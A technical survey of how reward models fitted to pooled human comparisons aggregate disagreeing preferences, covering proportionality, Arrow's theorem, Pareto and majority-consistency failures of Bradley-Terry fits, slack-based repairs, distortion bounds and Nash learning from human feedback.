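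Some evidence suggests that the normal model describes language models fairly well. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) replaced human annotators with a reward model of 70 billion parameters. They trained much smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its comparisons, then optimized against the small models. The gain, as scored by the large model, grew approximately with the square root of the logarithm of the number of training comparisons, and this law had an R² of 97 to 99 per cent. They argue that optimizing a reward is much like using noisy comparisons to pick the best of a series of independent normal draws.

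Their experiment has a single source of preferences, so its losses come from too little data rather than from disagreement. More comparisons bring a pooled fit closer to the population's average direction, but they don't change the angle between that direction and a particular annotator's, so the loss from disagreement remains.

### The worst-off group in each batch

Long-run proportionality lets a group make up for a bad batch with a good one. Baharav and colleagues also consider a stricter standard that doesn't. Let $a_i(X)$ be the proportion of pairs in batch $X$ on which the reward agrees with type $i$, whose share of the population is $\alpha_i$. The per-batch level is

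$$\mathbb{E}_X\left[\min_i \frac{a_i(X)}{\alpha_i}\right].$$

The per-batch level takes the worst-off type in each batch and averages over batches, while the long-run level averages each type's results over batches and then takes the worst-off type. The per-batch level can be lower than the long-run level but never higher, because different types may be worst off in different batches.

For example, suppose that a third of the population and the other two thirds have exactly opposite vectors, and that batches contain three normally distributed items. The minority's fair share is one pair per batch and the majority's is two. The angular mean lies 60 degrees from the majority's vector and gives both groups exactly their shares in the long run. In individual batches, the results are:

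| Pairs that go the minority's way | Probability | Minority's level | Majority's level | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 41% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 19% | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 7% | 3 | 0 | 0 |

In this example, the long-run level is 1, but the per-batch level is only 0.51. Changing the weights hardly helps, because the best fixed linear reward reaches about 0.52 per batch.

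Baharav and colleagues prove that no fixed linear rule can guarantee a per-batch level of 1 for batches of three or more items. For every such batch size, they construct a population on which every fixed linear rule falls short, whatever the distribution of items. (Batches of two fail for a trivial reason, because nobody can divide one pair between two groups. The theorem avoids this objection by giving every type a whole number of pairs as its fair share.)

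Their population has two opposed types, and the smaller one's fair share is a single pair. The lower of the two levels cannot exceed 1 in any batch. If no pair goes the minority's way, the minority's level is 0, and if at least one does, the majority has at most its fair share. So it is enough to find batches that occur with positive probability and in which the lower level is 0. If the reward equals the majority's vector, this is true of every batch. Otherwise, the scores from the reward's vector and the minority's vector both increase along a line halfway between the two vectors. When all the items lie close to that line, the reward agrees with the minority on every pair, and the majority's level is 0.

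The theorem does not establish how large the shortfall is, and it can be tiny. For batches of 100, the minority in the construction makes up 1/4,950 of the population. Under the angular mean, it wins one pair per batch on average, but none in roughly 37 per cent of batches. Tilting the reward a quarter of a degree further towards the minority would give it about eight pairs on average and almost always at least one. This would barely affect the majority, and the per-batch level would be above 0.99.

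A second theorem limits the gap between the two standards. For any fixed linear rule and any distribution from which the items are independent draws,

$$\text{per-batch} \;\ge\; \text{long-run} - \frac{1}{\alpha_{\min}}\sqrt{\frac{\min\{\ln n,\; 16d\ln(e\lfloor m/2\rfloor/d)\}}{2\lfloor m/2\rfloor}},$$

where $\alpha_{\min}$ is the smallest type's share, $n$ is the number of types and $d$ is the number of features. The denominator under the root comes from the $m/2$ independent pairs in the U-statistic argument, so making the batch four times as large roughly halves the gap.

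The smallest share matters because the level divides a type's agreement by its share. If agreement falls 5 points short, a type's level drops by 0.1 if it makes up half the population and by 0.5 if it makes up a tenth. The number of types matters because with more types, at least one is more likely to fall short by chance in a given batch. This effect is weak, since the gap depends on $n$ only through $\sqrt{\ln n}$.

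The term with $d$ appears because, when there are only a few features, many types must have vectors that are close together. People with similar vectors do well or badly in the same batches, so the types' results can't all vary independently. In practice this term never helps. With two features and batches of 200, it is smaller than $\ln n$ only if there are more than $10^{68}$ types.

For opposed groups of 60 and 40 per cent under the angular mean, the theorem's guarantees are well below the levels that a normal approximation predicts for normally distributed items:

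| Batch size | Guaranteed per-batch level | Approximate actual level |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| 200 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

The guarantee soon becomes useless as the number of small types grows. With 100 equal types, $1/\alpha_{\min}$ is 100, and at a batch size of 200 the gap in the theorem is 15, far more than the long-run level of 1 that the angular mean guarantees. But in Baharav and colleagues' experiments on real people's vectors, the two levels converged quickly.

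As batches grow, a rule's treatment of each group becomes more consistent, but not necessarily fairer. In the 170-degree example, the pooled fit agrees with the minority on 16 per cent of pairs. Agreement is sometimes much higher in small batches by luck, but in large ones it is about 16 per cent almost every time.

### A rule that adapts to each batch

The impossibility result applies only to rules that use the same weights every time. Patrick Lederer's Proportional Sequential Borda rule, from *Proportional Representation in Rank Aggregation*, instead combines the groups' rankings of each batch afresh. Every group starts with a budget equal to its fair share of the pairs. The rule then fills the ranking from the top:

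1. It gives each remaining item a Borda score, in which each group's budget multiplies the number of remaining items that the group ranks below it.
2. It places the item with the highest score next. The price is the number of items still left to place.
3. The groups pay in proportion to their contributions to the winning score, but never more than they have left.

Suppose three items lie on a line, and two thirds of the population rank them A, B, C while one third rank them C, B, A. The majority has a budget of 2 and the minority has a budget of 1. The scores are 4 for A, 3 for B and 2 for C, so A is placed first, at a price of 2. Only the majority contributed to A's score, so the majority pays the whole price and has nothing left. Only the minority has any budget left, so C is placed second. The resulting ranking, A, C, B, agrees with the majority on two pairs and with the minority on one,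 in proportion to their sizes.

If B lies between A and C on a line, no linear reward can rank B last, so a fixed linear rule must return either A, B, C or C, B, A, and either ranking leaves one group with nothing.

A group never pays more for an item than the number of pairs it gains from that item's placement, because the winning item scores at least as high as the group's own favourite among those remaining. When the ranking is complete, the groups together have at most 0.75 of a pair's worth of budget left. Each group is therefore guaranteed at least its fair share of pairs, rounded down to a whole number, in every batch.

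The guarantee covers people who rank the batch identically, even if their preference vectors differ. In a small batch, slightly different vectors often produce the same ranking, so people with similar vectors can count as one group. This improves on the angular mean, whose guarantee treats every distinct vector as a separate type. If a group makes up a share $s$ of the population and its members' rankings differ, Lederer proves that they agree on average with at least $s/4$ of the pairs, minus a small constant number. This bound is weak for large groups, but unlike the corresponding guarantee for the Squared Kemeny rule, it doesn't vanish for groups below a quarter of the population.

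The rule requires each group's ranking of every new batch, so a developer needs a model of each group's preferences while the system is running. The rule also doesn't give items scores that carry over from one batch to the next. In the example, C ranks above B when A is in the batch. Without A, the majority decides the only pair, and B ranks above C.

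## Unanimity and majority: what fitted rewards violate and what repairs cost

Unlike the Proportional Sequential Borda rule, a fixed reward ranks any two items in the same order in every batch. But it must sometimes rank a pair against the majority's preference, and a fitted linear reward can even rank A below B when every annotator prefers A to B.

### Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

Suppose items A, B and C have the features (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and three annotators have the following weights:

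| Annotator's weights | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −2) | 0 | −1 | −2 | A, B, C |
| (2, 1) | 0 | 2 | 1 | B, C, A |
| (−1, 1) | 0 | −1 | 1 | C, A, B |

Two of the three annotators prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle, and any ranking contradicts the majority on at least one pair. The pooled Bradley–Terry fit sets both weights to zero because each item wins half of its comparisons.

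Linear preferences rule out majority cycles only in special cases. If the three items lie on a line, linear annotators can hold only two rankings, one the reverse of the other, so majorities can't form a cycle. Cycles are also impossible if there are only two types of annotator, because the larger type decides every pair.

A different statistical model could represent the cycle, but it would be harder to fit. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (Makhijani and Ugander, 2018) proves that no parametric model with a concave log-likelihood can produce cyclical preferences. Concavity makes the Bradley–Terry model easy to fit, because any local optimum is also a global one. The paper's model takes a majority vote among several independent models, each with its own score for every item. Three such models are enough to produce cycles of any length and strength.

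Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining rankings of three or more items can meet all of these conditions:

- It returns a ranking for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It puts A above B whenever everybody does.
- Its order of two items depends only on how people order those two.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

Annotators with linear rewards can rank three items in any of the six possible orders, as long as the items don't lie on a line in feature space. Arrow's theorem therefore applies to those three items, and any method that turns such rankings into a reward must violate at least one of Arrow's conditions. When a model fitted to pooled comparisons can give each item its own score, it ranks items by Borda score. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, because removing C from the data can change the order of A and B.

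Arrow's theorem doesn't imply that a fitted reward will overrule a unanimous preference, and a Borda ranking never does. The theorem also covers only rankings, whereas noisy answers carry some information about how strongly people feel. Some rules satisfy a slightly relaxed version of its conditions. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (Holliday, 2020) weakens the third condition and shows that the weaker version, together with five widely accepted axioms, singles out a workable voting procedure called Split Cycle.

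### A fit that overrules everyone

Ge and colleagues found a failure that Arrow's theorem does not predict. They consider linear rewards that minimize a total loss of the form

$$\sum_{A \ne B} n_{A \succ B}\;\ell\big(r(B) - r(A)\big),$$

where $n_{A \succ B}$ is the number of annotators who prefer A to B and $\ell$ is the penalty for each answer. The Bradley–Terry model has $\ell(x) = \ln(1 + e^x)$. Their theorem covers every penalty that falls below $\ell(0)$ somewhere and is either convex and never decreasing, or strictly convex. This includes the Bradley–Terry loss and the hinge and exponential losses, which are common in machine learning.

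For any such loss, the best linear reward violates two axioms on some population with linear preferences. Pareto optimality requires the reward to rank A above B if every annotator does. Pairwise majority consistency requires the reward to produce the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking is feasible.

The construction has three items and a slightly shifted copy of each. In the version below, 60 per cent of annotators have the weights (1, 3) and 40 per cent have (−1, 0). They answer without noise, and every pair of items appears equally often.

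| Item | Features | Majority's score | Minority's score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 5 | −2 | 0.53 |
| A′ | (1.9, 1) | 4.9 | −1.9 | 0.51 |
| B | (1, 1) | 4 | −1 | 0.31 |
| B′ | (0.9, 1) | 3.9 | −0.9 | 0.29 |
| C′ | (−0.1, 0.05) | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.02 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every annotator prefers C′ to C, but the Bradley–Terry fit, with weights of about (0.22, 0.09), ranks C above C′ and predicts that only 49.6 per cent of annotators prefer C′. The fit also fails majority consistency, because the majority's own ranking is feasible and agrees with the majority on every pair, but the fit returns a different one.

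The proof first places each copy at the same point as its original. Each comparison between two different points then occurs four times, and the comparisons between an item and its own copy add a constant to the loss. The best fit is therefore the same as for A, B and C alone. A linear reward with two features can give any scores to three items that don't lie on a line, and the best fit gives A, B and C scores of 0.54, 0.27 and 0.

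A and B differ by one unit of the first feature, so the first weight must be 0.27. B and C differ by one unit of each feature, but their scores also differ by 0.27, so the second weight must be zero. If we move the copies a tiny distance $\varepsilon$ away, with C′ at $(-\varepsilon, \delta\varepsilon)$, the best weights barely change. Having less of the first feature therefore lowers the score of C′ by about $0.27\varepsilon$, while having more of the second raises it by almost nothing.

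The published proof gives the majority the weights (1, 1), with $\delta$ between 0 and 1. These weights put C above C′, which contradicts the ranking the proof needs. Weights of $(1, K)$ produce the right ranking for any $K$ greater than $1/\delta$; the table uses $\delta = 0.5$ and $K = 3$. Nasipuri and colleagues also note that the published weight vector is wrong and that the theorem still holds after the correction.

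Among the six training items, the reversed pair is nearly a tie for both groups, with C′ better than C by 1 per cent of the majority's utility range and 5 per cent of the minority's. But on new items, the reward can reverse large unanimous preferences. An item with the features (−1, 1) is better than C by 2 for the majority and by 1 for the minority, but its fitted score is −0.13. If the feature differences within new pairs were spread evenly over all directions, the two groups would agree on 40 per cent of the pairs, and the reward would reverse about two thirds of those.

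If there is any direction that all annotators like, a linear reward agrees with every possible unanimous preference exactly when its weights are a sum of the annotators' preference vectors with nonnegative multipliers. The fitted weights in the example fail this condition because the minority's vector would need a multiplier of −0.19.

### Why training sacrifices the unanimous pair

In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) attribute the failure to a limited "budget". Disagreement keeps the fitted weights small, because a large gap in scores incurs a high loss on a pair where 40 per cent of the answers contradict it. If the disputed pairs' difference vectors span the whole feature space, they limit the weights in every direction.

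How the fit divides this limited total depends on the comparisons. Those in common directions or with long difference vectors affect the loss most. In the example, 14 of the 15 pairs are disputed, and the unanimous pair has one of the shortest difference vectors. Raising C′ from 0.02 below C to 0.02 above it would reduce that pair's loss by only 0.02, so a slightly worse fit on the other pairs is enough to outweigh the reduction.

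A limit on the weights can cause the same failure without any disagreement. Hollender and Kraiczy describe a case with one annotator and a reward model whose weights must have length one. The annotator's own weights are (0.5, 1), which give the items (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.1, 0.1) scores of 0.5, 0 and 0.05, so the third item ranks above the second. Two of the three comparisons involve the first item, which is far from the other two, so the best weights for the model lie only about 3 degrees from (1, 0). Those weights rank the third item last. Developers who limit the size of the weights to prevent overfitting could get this error.

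A reward that can give every item its own score avoids this problem. In *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020) prove that maximum likelihood then satisfies a version of Pareto optimality, for Bradley–Terry and many similar models. Suppose A beats B more often than it loses to B, and A also has more wins and fewer losses than B against every other item. If a fit gave A the lower score, exchanging the two scores would make the data more probable, so that fit can't be the maximum-likelihood one. A linear reward usually can't exchange just those two scores, because changing the weights also changes other items' scores.

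They define the axiom this way because a simpler version would be too strict for sparse data. Suppose A beats B a hundred times, B beats C once and C beats A once, with no other comparisons. Every recorded preference is unanimous, so a rule that satisfied all of them would have to score the three items equally, despite A's hundred wins over B.

A linear reward model can also violate monotonicity. Noothigattu and colleagues show that, with unrestricted scores, an extra answer preferring A to B never lowers A relative to any other item. Suppose instead that the score depends linearly on length alone, and that short, medium and long responses have lengths 0, 1 and 2. An extra answer preferring medium to short raises the weight on length, so the long response gains twice as much as the medium one, although the annotator did not judge the long response.

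Majority consistency fails even with unrestricted scores. Noothigattu and colleagues don't regard this as a defect in every application, since it happens when fitting a strong preference on one pair means going against a weak majority on another. Their result relies on some pairs being more common than others. Ge and colleagues show that a linear fit can fail when all pairs are equally common.

### Rules that follow majorities

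A developer could give each pair a single vote, for the item that most annotators prefer, and minimize the loss on those votes. Ge and colleagues prove that this achieves majority consistency for essentially any nondecreasing loss. If a feasible ranking agrees with every majority, scaling up the weights that produce it brings the loss arbitrarily close to its minimum. Any other ranking orders at least one pair against the majority and incurs a loss of at least $\ell(0)$ on that pair.

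Any linear rule that uses only the majority relation has to give up Pareto optimality, because a linear reward can't rank an item first if the item lies strictly inside the smallest convex shape that contains all the others. In one of Ge and colleagues' examples, six items lie one unit from the origin, in both directions along each of three axes, and a seventh lies inside the shape they form, at (1/4, 1/4, 1/4). Three annotators each care almost entirely about a different feature. They have different favourites, but they all rank the seventh item second. At least two of the three therefore prefer it to any given alternative, yet no linear reward can rank it first.

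The proof of the general result uses a similar compromise item, in an example with four features, nine items and five annotators. The compromise beats every other item by majority, but any linear reward must rank some item X above it. For each possible X, the five annotators can have rankings that produce this same majority relation and all place the compromise above X. A rule that uses only the majority relation gives the same answer for all these sets of rankings, and for at least one of them it ranks X above the compromise even though every annotator prefers the compromise.

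The linear Kemeny rule takes the strength of majorities into account by choosing the feasible ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements. On a fixed set of items, it therefore finds the linear reward with the lowest error. Ge and colleagues show that it satisfies majority consistency but can still violate Pareto optimality. The only reason their theorem about losses doesn't apply to it is that counting disagreements isn't a convex loss.

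Their own solution is a rule called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, which works as follows:

1. It lists the unanimous pairs and calculates every item's Copeland score, the number of other items it beats by majority.
2. It takes the items in order of score, and checks whether any weights would rank the item first while respecting all the unanimous pairs. The first item to pass gets the top position.
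3. It repeats the check for the next position, keeping the positions it has already filled, until the ranking is complete.

Each check is a linear programme, and ranking $m$ items takes on the order of $m^2$ checks. In the six-item example, the Copeland scores run from 5 for A down to 0 for C. The majority's ranking is feasible, so the rule returns that ranking, which places C′ above C.

The rule satisfies both axioms. It also ranks an item first if more than half the annotators do, and the winning item stays first if an annotator moves it up in their ranking. But it fails separability, because two groups can each produce the same ranking on their own and a different one when a developer combines their data. It also assumes that annotators' preferences are linear in the features. Otherwise, there may be no weights that satisfy all the unanimous pairs, and then the rule returns nothing.

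A ranking of known items also doesn't determine the scores of new ones. In the example, the weights (1, 3) and (1, 30) both produce the majority's ranking. A new item with the features (−10, 1) would score −7 and come last with the first weights, but would score 20 and come near the middle with the second.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* simulates a version of the six-item population with noisy answers. It avoids the error in the published proof by setting $\delta = 2$, for which the majority weights (1, 1) give the right ranking. The Bradley–Terry fit violated the two axioms more often as the amount of data increased, and with 2,000 comparisons per pair it violated both in all 30 runs, while the Copeland rule violated neither. But both methods usually ranked A, the minority's least favourite item, first, so switching to the Copeland rule did not help the minority when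 the system returned only the top item.

According to Nasipuri and colleagues, *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) also obtains both axioms by weighting the Bradley–Terry loss with majority indicators. This makes the fit rank items by Copeland score instead of Borda score. The result assumes that the reward can give each item any score, so it doesn't contradict the impossibility result for linear rewards.

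All these methods require identifying which item the majority prefers, and one answer per pair isn't enough to do that. Even five answers are often too few. If 60 per cent of the population prefer A, a majority of five randomly chosen people will still prefer B 32 per cent of the time. A three-to-two vote for the wrong item has little effect on a Bradley–Terry fit, but a majority rule treats it the same as a five-to-nothing vote.

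Majority consistency may not be desirable either. Hollender and Kraiczy point out that if the comparisons cover every direction and there are two types of annotator, the axiom requires the reward to match the larger type's vector exactly. If one type's share fell from 51 to 49 per cent, the reward would switch to the other type's vector. Majority consistency also conflicts with individual proportionality, because the reward would disagree with a smaller group with opposite preferences on every pair.

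### More flexible rewards

Making the reward more flexible than linear does not guarantee that it satisfies Pareto. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, for any degree $k$, there is a population for which the best polynomial reward of degree at most $k$ violates both axioms. Two features and three annotators are enough, even when each annotator's own preferences are linear.

Their construction again starts with two items that have identical features. They place the other items so that a linear function that decreases in both features matches the scores an unrestricted fit would choose. They use enough items that no other polynomial of the allowed degree matches those scores. They then separate the two items slightly, giving one more of both features. Every annotator prefers that item, but the fitted polynomial is still close to the linear function and scores the other item higher.

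For a reward of degree $k$, they need $k(k+1) + 2$ items, which is four for a linear reward, eight for a quadratic one and 112 for degree ten. They prove a similar Pareto failure for neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded parameters. Their construction uses 27 items for a hidden layer of two units and about 1.5 billion for a layer of 1,000. Smaller examples may exist, but these numbers aren't evidence that wide networks will often fail this way.

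The theorem applies when the reward's flexibility is fixed before the data is chosen. For any given set of items, a sufficiently flexible reward can give each item any score. Noothigattu and colleagues' guarantee then applies, so the reward would satisfy the axiom on those items, but not necessarily on new ones. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the failure also occurs for deeper networks on a frozen embedding and for transformers of a fixed size.

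### Changing the comparisons

Because the fit depends on which comparisons are common, a developer can also try to change the comparisons. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a linear fit respects every unanimous preference, even on pairs absent from the data, if the difference vectors all have the same length and point equally often in every direction. The theorem covers the Bradley–Terry loss and many other losses, and requires at least two annotators with different preference directions.

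With such symmetrical data, each annotator's part of the loss depends only on the length of the reward's weight vector and its angle from the annotator's vector. A smaller angle always gives a smaller loss. Suppose every annotator likes a direction $x$ but the reward doesn't increase along it. Tilting the reward's vector towards $x$ without changing its length can reduce its angle from every annotator's vector. This lowers the total loss, so the original reward was not the best fit. The same argument proves that the angular mean respects every unanimous preference.

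Even when the directions of the difference vectors are uniform, the Bradley–Terry fit can violate Pareto optimality if their lengths vary with direction. Hollender and Kraiczy show this in a counterexample with two weighted annotators. Uniform directions are not always necessary, though. When difference vectors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the pooled fit is a sum of the annotators' vectors with positive multipliers, so it respects all unanimous preferences. This holds even if the features are correlated, so correlation causes the failure only when the difference vectors also depart from this distribution.

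Developers can rescale the difference vectors to equal length before calculating the loss. Covering the directions evenly is much harder in an embedding with hundreds or thousands of features, because nobody can write a sensible response for every direction. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest finding the neglected directions, giving existing comparisons in those directions more weight and, if necessary, collecting new ones. They have not yet worked out how many comparisons this would take. Majority consistency can fail even with uniform data.

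Near-copies among the items can also distort a fit. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer A to B. Add B′, a slightly worse version of B, which everyone ranks just below it. If all pairs are compared equally often, A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons and B wins 70 per cent, because B beats B′ every time. A fit with unrestricted scores therefore moves B above A, although nobody's preference between them has changed. Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2020), in *Preference learning along multiple criteria*, mention that the Borda winner has this weakness, which they call failing a test of independence of clones.

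Language models often produce several similar responses to a prompt, so this problem arises in practice. Hollender and Kraiczy report that *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) solves it by reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss. Robustness to duplicates is a different requirement from respecting unanimous or majority preferences.

### Allowing exceptions for individual items

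Nasipuri and colleagues keep the linear reward but let each item depart from it. They add a separate number, called slack, to every item's score:

$$r(A) = \langle w, x_A \rangle + s_A.$$

In the first section's example, a weight of 1 on length and a slack of 1.001 for the medium response give the short, medium and long responses scores of 0, 2.001 and 2, so the medium response ranks first.

The method looks for the smallest total slack that satisfies the axioms:

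$$\min_{w,\,s} \sum_A |s_A| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \langle w, x_A - x_B \rangle + s_A - s_B \ge \eta, \quad |w_j| \le 1.$$

The first constraint applies to every pair in which a majority prefers A to B. $\eta$ is the smallest gap in scores that counts as a clear preference. If majorities form cycles, the method orders the items by how many majority contests they lose, fewest first, and drops the majorities that contradict this order. It never drops a unanimous pair, because if everyone prefers A to B, then A beats B and everything that B beats, so A comes earlier in the order.

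This linear programme always has a solution, because even with all weights at zero, slack alone can space $m$ items $\eta$ apart in the required order. The total slack is then $\eta\lfloor m^2/4 \rfloor$. Nasipuri and colleagues construct cases that need at least half that much. They emphasize that the total stays bounded as $m$ grows if $\eta$ is at most of order $1/m^2$, but this mostly reflects the choice of units, since a smaller required gap makes every slack smaller too.

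The drawback is that slack is specific to individual items, so developers have only the weights to score new responses, and the weights that need the least slack may rank badly. In one four-item example, these weights reverse four of the six pairs, while weights that need more slack reverse only two. A second programme therefore adds a penalty $\lambda$ for every unit by which the weights alone fall short of the required gap on a pair. Raising $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on the weights and increases the slack, up to a limit.

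The weights depend only on the features and on which item the majority prefers in each pair, so Ge and colleagues' impossibility result applies to them. For some populations, the weights must rank a pair of items opposite to how every annotator ranks it.

Nasipuri and colleagues tested the method on data from the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that writes statements for groups to deliberate on. In each group, five people had ranked four statements. The researchers sampled 500 questions, with 2,000 statements, and represented each question and statement by a 768-feature embedding. The total slack was about 0.002, compared with an upper bound of 10 for the first programme.

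Using the weights alone, the second programme reversed 1.39 per cent of the majority preferences, compared with 17.51 per cent for a linear Bradley–Terry fit. The difference is 16.12 percentage points, which Nasipuri and colleagues call a 16.12 per cent reduction. The relative reduction was 92 per cent.

The comparison favours their method. They counted reversals on the same pairs that they had used for fitting, and with 768 features for about 3,000 pairs, a method that directly targets those reversals can remove most of them without learning anything general. The Bradley–Terry fit had a different objective and stopped after at most 100 optimization steps. When they reduced the number of features, most of the advantage disappeared:

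| Features | Majority pairs reversed, Bradley–Terry | Majority pairs reversed, second programme | Unanimous pairs reversed, Bradley–Terry | Unanimous pairs reversed, second programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 25.7% | 23.5% | 8.3% | 9.3% |
| 250 | 23.9% | 20.6% | 6.3% | 8.0% |
| 500 | 20.5% | 13.3% | 3.3% | 5.1% |
| 768 | 17.5% | 1.4% | 2.2% | 0.4% |

With 500 features or fewer, the plain Bradley–Terry fit reversed fewer unanimous preferences than the method designed to protect them. This is probably because that method counts every majority equally, while the Bradley–Terry loss gives a 5–0 vote much more influence than a 3–2 vote. When no set of weights can satisfy every pair, the Bradley–Terry fit reverses close majorities first.

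### Constructed cases and ordinary data

The constructions prove that an ordinary fit comes with no guarantee, but they place items in unusual positions and don't show how often violations occur. The deliberation data allow a rough estimate, since the reported rates imply that about 760 of the 3,000 pairs were unanimous and that the Bradley–Terry fit with all 768 features reversed about 17 of them.

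Even these 17 may not be violations in Ge and colleagues' sense. Their axiom concerns the preferences of everyone whose answers go into the fit, but only five people ranked each set of statements. If 80 per cent of the population prefer A, five random people will all prefer A about a third of the time. The wider population may therefore disagree on some of the reversed pairs, and reversing them may have been correct.

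Strict unanimity is rare in large groups. If each of 40 annotators independently has a 95 per cent chance of preferring A, all 40 will prefer it only 13 per cent of the time. Pareto optimality therefore constrains the ranking of few pairs, and a reward can satisfy it while overruling 39 of the 40 annotators. Hollender and Kraiczy argue that the axiom matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A response that is better on all three should score higher, and a developer can test this on new responses.

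Reversals of majority preferences were much more common in the deliberation data, at 17 to 26 per cent of pairs for the Bradley–Terry fits on 500 questions. A reversal violates majority consistency only if some linear reward could have satisfied every majority at once. These percentages also don't measure how much anyone lost.

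## How much average utility a single reward can lose

A reward that reverses a pair may lower people's average utility a lot or hardly at all. Gölz and colleagues measure this loss by distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility a method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A method with a distortion of 1 always reaches the best average, and one with a distortion of 2 can lose half of it.

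They consider a single prompt with a fixed set of responses. Each user assigns every response a utility $u$ between 0 and 1 and follows the Bradley–Terry model, choosing A over B with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(A) - u(B)))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ describes how closely users' choices follow their utilities. This $\beta$ is different from the training setting $\beta$ in the first section. When $\beta = 1$, a user chooses a response with utility 1 over one with utility 0 only 73 per cent of the time, compared with 99.3 per cent when $\beta = 5$.

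The developer has unlimited comparisons, but each may come from a different user. The standard pipeline fits one score per response, then looks for the policy (a set of probabilities over responses) with the highest expected score. It usually penalizes the policy for drifting from the starting model, or reference policy. The developer may instead limit the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the probabilities have moved. The penalty and the limit are equivalent, provided the benchmark is the best policy that drifts no further.

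### Two lines around the logistic curve

If the chance of choosing A rose in a straight line with the utility gap, the share of people who prefer A would reveal the difference in average utility exactly. The logistic curve bends, but it stays between two straight lines. For a gap $d$ between 0 and 1, it lies below its tangent at zero and above the line that joins its values at gaps of 0 and 1:

$$s_\beta\, d \;\le\; \sigma(\beta d) - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\le\; \tfrac{\beta}{4}\, d, \qquad s_\beta = \sigma(\beta) - \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

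For negative gaps the two lines change places. Combining the cases and averaging over people gives a limit on the share $p(A, B)$ who prefer A, in terms of the average utilities $\bar u$:

$$p(A, B) - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\le\; \tfrac{\beta}{4}\,\bar u(A) - s_\beta\,\bar u(B).$$

If at least half the answers favour A, the left side is zero or more, so

$$\bar u(B) \;\le\; \frac{\beta/4}{s_\beta}\,\bar u(A) \;=\; \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}\;\bar u(A).$$

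The factor in front of $\bar u(A)$ is the curve's steepest slope divided by its average slope. It is 1.08 at $\beta = 1$, 2.53 at $\beta = 5$, and close to $\beta/2$ for large $\beta$. So at $\beta = 5$, a response that wins a majority against another has at least 39 per cent of the other's average utility.

### A loss that no method can avoid

Gölz and colleagues prove that, with one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a smaller loss than this factor. Their proof uses populations that produce identical data. Suppose there are 100 responses and $\beta = 5$. About 2.5 per cent of users value one special response at 1 and the rest at 0. Everyone else values the special response at 0 and all the others at 0.01. The minority nearly always chooses the special response, while the majority chooses it slightly less than half the time. These effects cancel, so every pair of responses splits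 50 to 50.

The special response has an average utility of 0.0247, compared with 0.0098 for each of the others. But the data would look the same if any other response were the special one, so no method can do better than picking at random. A random pick is wrong 99 times in 100, and the expected loss is a factor of 2.5. With more responses and a smaller utility in place of 0.01, the loss approaches the factor above. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) shows that choosing each pair based on earlier answers doesn't help, since every answer is still a fair coin toss.

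The possible loss in this example is small because even the best response has an average utility of only 0.0247 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the same construction can produce substantial losses. If 42 per cent of users want only the special response and the other 58 per cent value each alternative at 0.35, every pair again splits evenly. The special response then averages 0.42 and the others 0.20. The ratio is smaller, about 2, but a wrong guess loses about a fifth of the scale.

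Several answers from each user could reveal the special response, as the section on pooled fits explained for average utility in general. The bound still applies to every method that gives a response at most an equal share of the probability when it loses a majority vote against each of the others. Most sensible voting rules and the usual training methods meet this condition.

Noise in people's answers makes these guarantees possible. Noiseless answers carry no information about how strongly people prefer one response to another. With such answers, even the best randomized rule has a distortion that grows with the square root of the number of responses, under the usual assumptions of voting theory. With Bradley–Terry noise, the bound doesn't depend on the number of responses. However, noise takes more data to average out. The main error term from limited data is proportional to $1/\beta$,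 so halving $\beta$ requires about four times as many comparisons for the same error.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2024, attains the unavoidable factor exactly. It uses a model that reads two responses and predicts what share of annotators would prefer the first, rather than fitting a score to each response. It then looks for a policy that wins at least half the time, on average, against any other policy. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that such a policy exists because the search is a two-player game in which one side's wins are the other's losses, and von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees an equilibrium.

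Voting theorists already knew this rule as maximal lotteries, which *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) traces to Peter Fishburn's work of 1984. In the circular majority from the first section, 60 per cent prefer A to B, 60 per cent prefer B to C and 80 per cent prefer C to A. The maximal lottery returns B 60 per cent of the time, and A and C 20 per cent of the time each. Any fixed response wins half its comparisons against this mixture. A fitted reward ranks C first, so a policy optimized enough against it always returns C.

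NLHF is optimal because its policy wins at least half the time against every allowed policy, including the one with the highest average utility. The inequality for win rates applies to policies as well as single responses, so the highest average utility is at most the unavoidable factor times the NLHF policy's.

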